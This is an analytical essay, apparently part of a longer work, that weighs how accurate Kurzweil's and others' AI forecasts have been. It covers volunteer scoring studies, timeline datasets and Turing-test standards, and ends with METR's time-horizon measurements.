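Rennie also complained that the best predictions were not original. Kurzweil's admirers often praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French had been doing so since the 1980s on Minitel, a network whose terminals the government gave to telephone subscribers. A lack of originality is a good reason not to treat Kurzweil as a prophet, but it doesn't affect whether his predictions came true.

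### How wording and splitting change a score

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 shows how much a prediction's score depends on who scores it. Kurzweil wrote that cables "are disappearing" and, in the next sentence, that communication between components "uses short-distance wireless technology". The components he named were keyboards, printers, displays, microphones and pointing devices such as mice.

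Kurzweil's prediction that cables "are disappearing" was true in 2009 if it described a trend, because wireless devices were spreading, but false if it meant that few cables were left. He chose the first reading and pointed out that he had not said the cables would be gone.

The scorer must next decide what "uses" means. Some components of every kind on the list were wireless by 2009, so a lenient scorer can accept all five kinds. A stricter scorer asks whether most components of each kind were wireless. Suppose this scorer accepts microphones, because of wireless telephone headsets, and rejects the other four.

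Finally, the scorer has to decide whether the passage contains one prediction, two (one per sentence), or six (one per kind of component). The table assumes that both scorers accept "are disappearing" as a trend, and that a prediction is true only if all its parts are.

| Reading of "uses" | One prediction | Two predictions | Six predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some components of each kind are wireless | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
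| Most components of each kind are wireless | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 6 |

The same words can therefore score anything from 0% to 100%, and they can carry six times as much weight in the total.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can turn a failure into a partial success. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who scored these as two statements marked the first false and the second true, so the prediction scored 50% even though the intelligent roads never came. Kurzweil similarly earned two hits from one sentence about video games, one for immersive sights and sounds and another for the lack of a convincing sense of touch. Splitting can also lower his score, because one mistake counts as four if three statements depend on a fourth that is false.

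### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper that distinguished grind from insight, wanted a more independent judgement. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first scored ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself. He found five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and could not classify the other.

He then divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forums LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked, from 10 to all 172. They made 531 judgements, about three per statement, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false".

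The companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the volunteers' instructions. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, because Armstrong thought he had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. They did not mark him down for obvious predictions, but did not give him the benefit of the doubt when he was vague. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have used it to do better than someone who didn't.

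Of the statements they assessed, the nine volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. The second group's result is less reliable because its members chose which statements to judge. They were also not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, which may explain part of the difference. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

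In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Thirty-four people took part, 24 of whom judged every statement, for a total of 3,078 judgements. Armstrong asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019. This mattered for two predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which were false in 2019 but had just come true in the pandemic.

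| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 (nine volunteers) | Predictions for 2019 (34 volunteers) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Undecided | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | about 50% |

All the volunteers agreed on only five of the 105 statements, and they judged all five false. Each was about virtual reality or feeling physically present with someone far away. One was that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available, and another was that people would often prefer virtual sex even with a partner nearby. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

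Predictions about virtual reality lowered the 2019 score only slightly. If 15 of the 105 statements were about it and every volunteer marked all of them false, removing them would raise the share of true or weakly true judgements from 24% to about 28% (0.24 × 105/90). Most of the decline since 2009 must have come from other subjects.

### Luu's stricter count

In 2022 the blogger Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Counting three more that he considered arguable raised the score to 7 of 62, or 11%. He used this list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it to support the claim of 86% accuracy. The list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019, so Luu's scores and the 86% figure do not measure quite the same thing.

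Luu read each prediction as written and required every part to be true. Kurzweil had said that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this false because only the part about neural networks came true. That rule is defensible, but the part about neural networks matters much more for judging a forecast about AI, and Kurzweil got it right at a time when few people expected it. Luu also declined to score several predictions about computing speed because he considers raw calculations per second almost meaningless. Kurzweil's case for 2029 begins with those predictions, so Luu's count is less useful for judging that case.

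Luu also criticised Armstrong's method. The figure of 12% for 2019 is the share of all judgements that were "true", not the share of predictions. When Luu averaged the judgements on each statement, only 3 of the 105 came closest to "true", while 32 came closest to "false". But averaging sets a very high standard. If eight people out of ten call a statement true (1 on the scale) and two call it false (5), the average is

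(8 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.8,

which is closest to "weakly true". Taking the most common answer to each statement instead gives about 14 true statements out of 105, close to Armstrong's 12%. Luu's criticism is stronger for the 2009 assessment, where only two volunteers judged more than half the statements.

### What the percentages can show

A score of 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how other people would have done. Armstrong pointed out that a prediction can usually fail in many more ways than it can succeed, so even 30% is far better than chance. But forecasters don't guess at random, and some of the predictions were easy. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered noting in the margins of Kurzweil's book, while still at school, which predictions seemed right. Similar notes from a few hundred readers would have made a good baseline. The closest substitute is Luu's strict scoring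 of other futurists, in which the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

The predictions also depend on one another. If computers improve more slowly than Kurzweil expected, his predictions about laptops, wearable devices and virtual reality can all fail together. With n statements whose outcomes have an average correlation of r, the number of independent statements that would be equally informative is

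n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, 172 statements carry only as much information as 172/18.1, or between nine and ten, independent ones. The standard error of a 42% score then rises from about 4 percentage points to about 16. The 0.1 figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a long list of predictions can be weak evidence of a forecaster's general ability.

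Kurzweil's score fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. If it fell by the same proportion again, about 14% of his 1999 predictions for 2029 would come true. This is a very rough guide, because different volunteers produced the two scores under different rules, but it suggests that someone in 1999 should have doubted any particular prediction for 2029. By 2026, what AI can do is much better evidence about his prediction of human-level AI.

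### Right direction, ten years early

A more sympathetic reading of this record is that Kurzweil gets the direction right but sets his dates about ten years too early. Some readers thought that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, at least two patterns are possible. His predictions may all come true ten years late, or they may all take twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999. Both patterns give 2019 for the 2009 predictions, but they give very different dates for human-level AI.

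| Kurzweil's date | If everything is ten years late | If everything takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029 would help distinguish the patterns. But a higher score would be only weak evidence that Kurzweil is unusually good at predicting the direction of technology. He mostly predicts that some technology will exist or be common, and such predictions tend to stay true once they come true, so almost any technological optimist's score rises with time.

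Some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong in ways that a delay doesn't fully explain. He expected carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent material for computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that in 2016 Kurzweil gave the date as 2029. The predicted date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, so the forecast was not late by a fixed amount.

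Luu also questions how much credit a forecaster deserves for being bold but early. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as continued economic growth, and that his bold ones failed. If all of his predictions had been bold and about ten years early, he would have been worth listening to even though he would have lost every bet on them.

The most plausible reason for a delay is that Kurzweil expected computing prices to fall to a given level seven to twelve years before they did. This error matters more for predictions about consumer products than for those about human-level AI, because a laboratory can spend more when computing is expensive, but a household usually won't.

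Many of the failed predictions also required people to change their habits. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation, using software far more accurate than human transcribers. Luu thinks speech recognition became usable around 2013, though its output still needed major corrections. In 2022 he found that speech had not replaced the keyboard. By contrast, a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 would fulfil Kurzweil's forecast even if hardly anyone used it.

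His predictions about what machines can do are therefore a better guide, although there are few clear examples. In his 1990 book he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected a supercomputer capable of 20 petaFLOPS by 2009, but IBM planned to have one running in 2012. He also expected translation software good enough for ordinary conversation by 2009, but it arrived only in the late 2010s. If his 2029 prediction is off by similar amounts, the actual date would fall between 2028 and the late 2030s.

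## What the record of AI timeline forecasts shows

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and most of his predictions whose dates have passed were about technologies other than human-level AI. Researchers have also collected many people's forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, to see whether anyone has shown skill at predicting this.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, had compiled it from the literature. Ninety-five gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the date to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

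He and Sotala had reasons to expect the forecasts to be poor. Studies of expert judgement find that experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their distribution was much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that recent forecasts might well share the errors of the failed ones. A common explanation for forecasts of about twenty years is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far off for the forecast to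 be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

The failed predictions are weak evidence, however. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, no matter how skilled the forecaster. All fifteen failures concern the same event, so they are not independent mistakes. The chart also includes only forecasts that had failed by 2012, so it would leave out a 1965 prediction that AI was sixty years away.

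Nor is it always a mistake to keep saying "twenty years". Suppose the chance of human-level AI is 3.4% every year. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then

1 − 0.966<sup>20</sup> ≈ 50%,

and it is still 50% after ten years in which nothing has happened. But sixty years without human-level AI would be three such periods in a row, which has a probability of only one in eight. Someone who had said "twenty years" since the early 1950s should therefore have begun to doubt the 3.4% by 2012.

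AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, shows that people who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long as people who made them later. This similarity is less surprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance with a probability of (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6% (AI Impacts, 2015).

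### What the "expert" column recorded

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction instead. One possible entry, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who gave an argument or a model would then have been counted as non-experts.

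Exactly 62 predictions carried that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post and blamed a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant. He also pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

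This dataset therefore supports neither the finding that experts do no better than non-experts nor the opposite. Even with correct labels, groups of 62 and 33 are so small that their shares could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living. Grace published his results:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
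|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The evidence for this is weaker than before. His new window is about 50% wider than the old one but holds the same share of all predictions, 36% (the old window held 34 of the original 95). Among AI researchers outside AGI, nearly as many chose dates more than 75 years away as chose dates in the new window.

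The differences between groups are clearer. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers at every level of optimism. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it, and the dataset can't separate these explanations.

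### The Maes–Garreau law

Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly had proposed this tendency as a law in 2007. He called it the Maes-Garreau Law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed it.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed the arrival of AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death, so most forecasters evidently did not base their dates on their own life expectancy.

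Kelly's own version of the law is looser. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is alive, and proposes that most favourable predictions fall by that date. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies this law but would fail Armstrong and Sotala's test. Kelly's version is harder to refute but also less damning, since a young forecaster with excellent reasons for an early date would satisfy it too.

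Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, so he fits even the strict version. Legg and Goertzel do not, because they would be in their fifties or early sixties on the dates they forecast.

### Do the failures of the 1960s count against 2010?

People who dismiss timeline forecasts often say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines ever since the field began. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many famous predictions to their original sources and found overconfidence, mostly between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would drive an explosive development in science in 1978. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

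Some of the most quoted examples of past AI forecasts are misleading. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article, by Brad Darrach, contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

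Most researchers in the early 1970s did not expect quick success. In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were too early, but most of them had thought it would take more than 20 years.

After about 1973 the forecasts nearly stopped. The collection contains only three predictions by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. There was therefore one wave of failed optimism about human-level AI, then a long quiet period, rather than a new wave of failed predictions every decade.

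Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 that included Legg's. People with different social contacts might have collected quite different forecasts, so he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

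How much the early failures matter depends on what caused them. One cause was slow hardware. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. That machine did about 12,000 calculations per second, roughly one eight-billionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Kurzweil and Legg corrected this mistake by starting their forecasts with computing power.

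The other cause was that the pioneers underestimated how much they still had to discover. Some thought that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, and that finding out how people think would take only a few years. Kurzweil's estimate of a decade to reverse engineer the brain and Legg's estimate of a decade to find algorithms to replace the cortex are judgements of the same kind. The failures of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust those two estimates, but not the rest of the argument.

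### Judging the sceptics

Some early sceptics were right for good reasons. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that the AI methods of his day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser had expected little from a critic with Dreyfus's background, but after reading the report he thought most of the criticism correct and impressive in hindsight. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also includes Dreyfus among its five case studies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer. The computer he described, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single part has a simple job, resembles a neural network.

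A sceptic can also score well without any insight. Someone who predicted every January for sixty-one years that human-level AI would not arrive that year would be right 98% of the time even if it arrived in the last year. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* similarly reports that the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones.

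Probabilities allow a fairer comparison. Suppose an optimist gives human-level AI a 3% chance each year and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. The probabilities they gave to its first arriving in year 61 are

optimist: 0.97<sup>60</sup> × 0.03 ≈ 0.48%

sceptic: 0.999<sup>60</sup> × 0.001 ≈ 0.09%

The optimist gave the actual outcome five times as much probability, despite having looked worse in each of the first sixty years.

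Rodney Brooks has exposed himself to more risk than most sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He updated several of them that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Here are some examples:

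| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks people up and drops them anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" |
| The agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models in 2023, by his reckoning |
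| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Not achieved by January 2026, by his reckoning |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration by summer 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
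| Space tourists fly below orbit more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Neither company in the business expected to manage this in 2026 |

A "no earlier than" prediction can be correct but uninformative. Brooks was right that electric cars would not reach 30% before 2027, but he acknowledges that they were far below that. Kurzweil's "by" dates have the opposite bias, since they can be wrong only if a technology comes late.

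Brooks also gives himself some of the latitude that Kurzweil did. He does not count the Waymo service against himself, because people intervene remotely when a car gets stuck and the service is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. Yet he allowed remote help when scoring his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities in 2025, so that prediction was safe under either definition, while his San Francisco prediction is wrong by eight years if remote help is allowed. His success with the "next big thing" is also debatable, because large language models are a form of deep learning. But he may have been too hard on himself about the conversational agent, because chatbots have been able to remember details from earlier conversations since 2024.

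Most of his clear successes concern physical machines and the speed at which people adopt them. Even there, he failed to predict how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It launched 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches by the end of 2025. His predictions closest to human-level AI are not due yet. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

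Other cautious forecasters have moved their dates much earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a median of 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The older forecast used a different definition of AGI, which required either AI cheap enough to fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation of the economy. The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole change.

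### Forecasts that came due in 2025

Predictions about the next year give forecasters the quick feedback that timeline forecasts lack. Epoch AI studied 421 people who had been surveyed around the start of 2025 about where AI would be at the end of that year. The survey's organisers had recruited them mainly through X and an AI newsletter. The group was optimistic about the pace of AI progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

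| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
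| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group predicted benchmark scores well, but its FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because some respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Part of the error on revenue came from an out-of-date starting figure, as the companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected the rate to only double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion. Even people who expected human-level AI within five years underestimated how fast customers would start paying for the technology.

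The results favour neither early nor late dates for human-level AI. Some people expect it late because they think high scores mean little, not because they expect scores to rise slowly.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, graded a different set of predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which Taylor marked mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked false in the relevant sense. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of the year. Taylor's own 2023 prediction that language models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle was too pessimistic.

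These results don't contradict Epoch's. Everyone in the survey answered the same questions, whereas Taylor collected predictions that had attracted notice. A prediction for next year usually attracts notice because it is bold, so, as Taylor points out, people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. A collection of such predictions will therefore make forecasters as a group look more optimistic than they are.

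*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* is the AI Futures Project's review of its own 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*. It reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. But the leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted, and AI was speeding up AI research less than expected.

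### When some guess is bound to be right

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, people will remember Kurzweil's forecast and forget most of the others. They could easily overrate him, because the forecasts Armstrong and Sotala collected covered almost every decade of the century, so at least one was likely to be close by chance.

Imagine 100 people who know nothing about AI and spread their dates evenly over the 90 years from 2011 to 2100. Count a forecast as right if it falls within two years of the event, which gives each person a window of five years. The chance that all of them miss is only

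(85/90)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.3%.

Somebody will almost certainly look like a prophet, so the mere existence of a correct forecast is no evidence that anyone can predict AI.

A correct forecast is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people are skilled and each has a 50% chance of being right, while each of the other 90 has a 5/90 chance of being right by luck. On average, five skilled forecasters and five lucky ones will name the right date. A correct date would therefore raise the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 50%. The same applies to a sceptic who named 2070, if human-level AI arrives then.

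The calculation treats the forecasters as independent, but they were not. Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil, and many of the futurists in the collection had argued with one another on the same mailing lists for years, so several correct dates from this group are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A forecaster's intermediate predictions help to separate skill from luck, because someone who only guessed the date has no reason to be right about the steps. Legg's intermediate predictions were more accurate than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil was further off about computing and wrong about the main way the software would be developed. If human-level AI arrives around 2028 or 2029, Legg's forecast will be better evidence of skill than Kurzweil's.

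## What would count as human-level AI, and how near systems of 2026 come

Kurzweil and Legg can be right about the date only if people agree that human-level AI has arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the panel used a demanding definition, and Huang could be right by a looser one.

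Much of the disagreement concerns uneven ability. A machine may be far better than most people at proving theorems but unable to design a useful experiment, which a good professional can do. Under some definitions, such strengths can make up for the weaknesses, while under others a single lasting weakness disqualifies the system.

### The terms of the wager

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the most detailed standard. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a committee of three runs the test. Each man serves on the committee or names someone who will, and those two members choose the third.

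The committee picks three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for one trial. All four candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

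Even if a computer imitated humans so well that the judges ranked the candidates at random, it would have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting the second condition in any one trial. A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to decide.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and the last test session is due that year. Committee members can call for an earlier one if they raise the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the "pass" credited to a chatbot called Eugene Goostman and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims of success.

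In 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On the same site, the median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" was April 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of that year. Different people answered the two questions, and the tests are not identical, but the gap suggests the 85% was not very firm.

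### Five minutes instead of two hours

The best-known result so far comes from a much shorter test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research service. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the human.

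Over 1,023 games, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, won 56% of its games. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% and LLaMa-3.1 only 38%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent, and it won 23% of its games.

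| | The wager | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Time for questions | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes shared between two candidates |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online participants |
| Judge's task | Call each candidate human or machine, then rank all four | Pick the human from a pair |
| Standard for passing | Convince two of three judges and rank as high as two of three people | Judges do no better than chance at finding the human |

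If each of the wager's judges had the same 73% chance of taking the machine for a human, the chance that at least two of the three would do so is

3 × 0.73<sup>2</sup> − 2 × 0.73<sup>3</sup> ≈ 82%.

At the 36% rate GPT-4.5 achieved without a persona, its chance of passing the wager's test falls to 30%. Both figures probably overstate its chances, because each judge in the wager has eight hours instead of five minutes. A single two-hour interview would run to more than 200 messages at the pace of Jones and Bergen's games.

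The judges also questioned the systems rather gently, making small talk in 61% of games. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or typed commands meant to override a model's instructions. Few of them tried either tactic, though a judge who had prepared for the wager certainly would. Nearly a quarter of judges picked ELIZA over a real person as the human, which also shows how little a judge can establish in five minutes.

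Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a participant was human. Some judges picked correctly because the person didn't know something that any AI would know. This supports Kurzweil's point that a machine has to hide its strengths to pass, and it means better models won't automatically do better at the test. To win the bet, a developer might have to train a model to convincingly imitate a person of ordinary ability, which customers have little reason to pay for.

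### Definitions based on tasks

Kurzweil's other standard, which he e-mailed to Marcus in 2024, is AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". This can mean matching a single graduate, who may know tax law or organic chemistry but seldom both. The machine would then need degree-level expertise in one field and ordinary competence at everything else. The standard can also mean doing whatever at least one educated person can do, which would require mastering every profession. Because of the word "any", one lasting gap is enough to fail the standard under either reading.

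Legg's "minimal AGI" is an easier standard than Kurzweil's, since it covers only what most people typically do, and most people don't do a graduate's work. Legg's "full AGI" is harder, because it includes the greatest human achievements.

According to The Decoder, Legg would test for minimal AGI by first giving a system a large set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with access to every detail of the system would spend months looking for something it could not do. He would say it had reached minimal AGI only if they found nothing. The search is important because developers can train a model for any published test, but not for questions nobody has thought of yet.

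Outsiders could not carry out this procedure without the developer's cooperation. The announcement would also come months after the system was finished, and by then the developer might have replaced it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months. A system finished in late 2028 might therefore meet Legg's date without anyone being able to show it until 2029.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

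The most widely quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as how long humans take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

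If that rate continued from November 2026 until the end of 2028, about 25 months, the horizon would double seven times and reach

27 × 2<sup>7</sup> ≈ 3,500 hours,

or more than a year and a half of full-time work. That is the simplest reason to think Legg's date is realistic.

The level is less certain than the trend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR needed new tasks because people could do most of the old ones in eight hours or less. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the old tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For the longest tasks, METR often had to guess how long a person would take.

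In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such guesses matter. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the trend by only about four months, which hardly affects a forecast for 2028. The trend itself could be wrong if METR's more difficult tasks went to more skilled people, because those people's times would understate how long an ordinary professional needs. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

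Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid progress before 2025 probably came from moving through this easier range, but the models of 2026 are far beyond it.

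The main limitation is that METR can automatically score only certain kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics for this reason. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

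### Ordinary work

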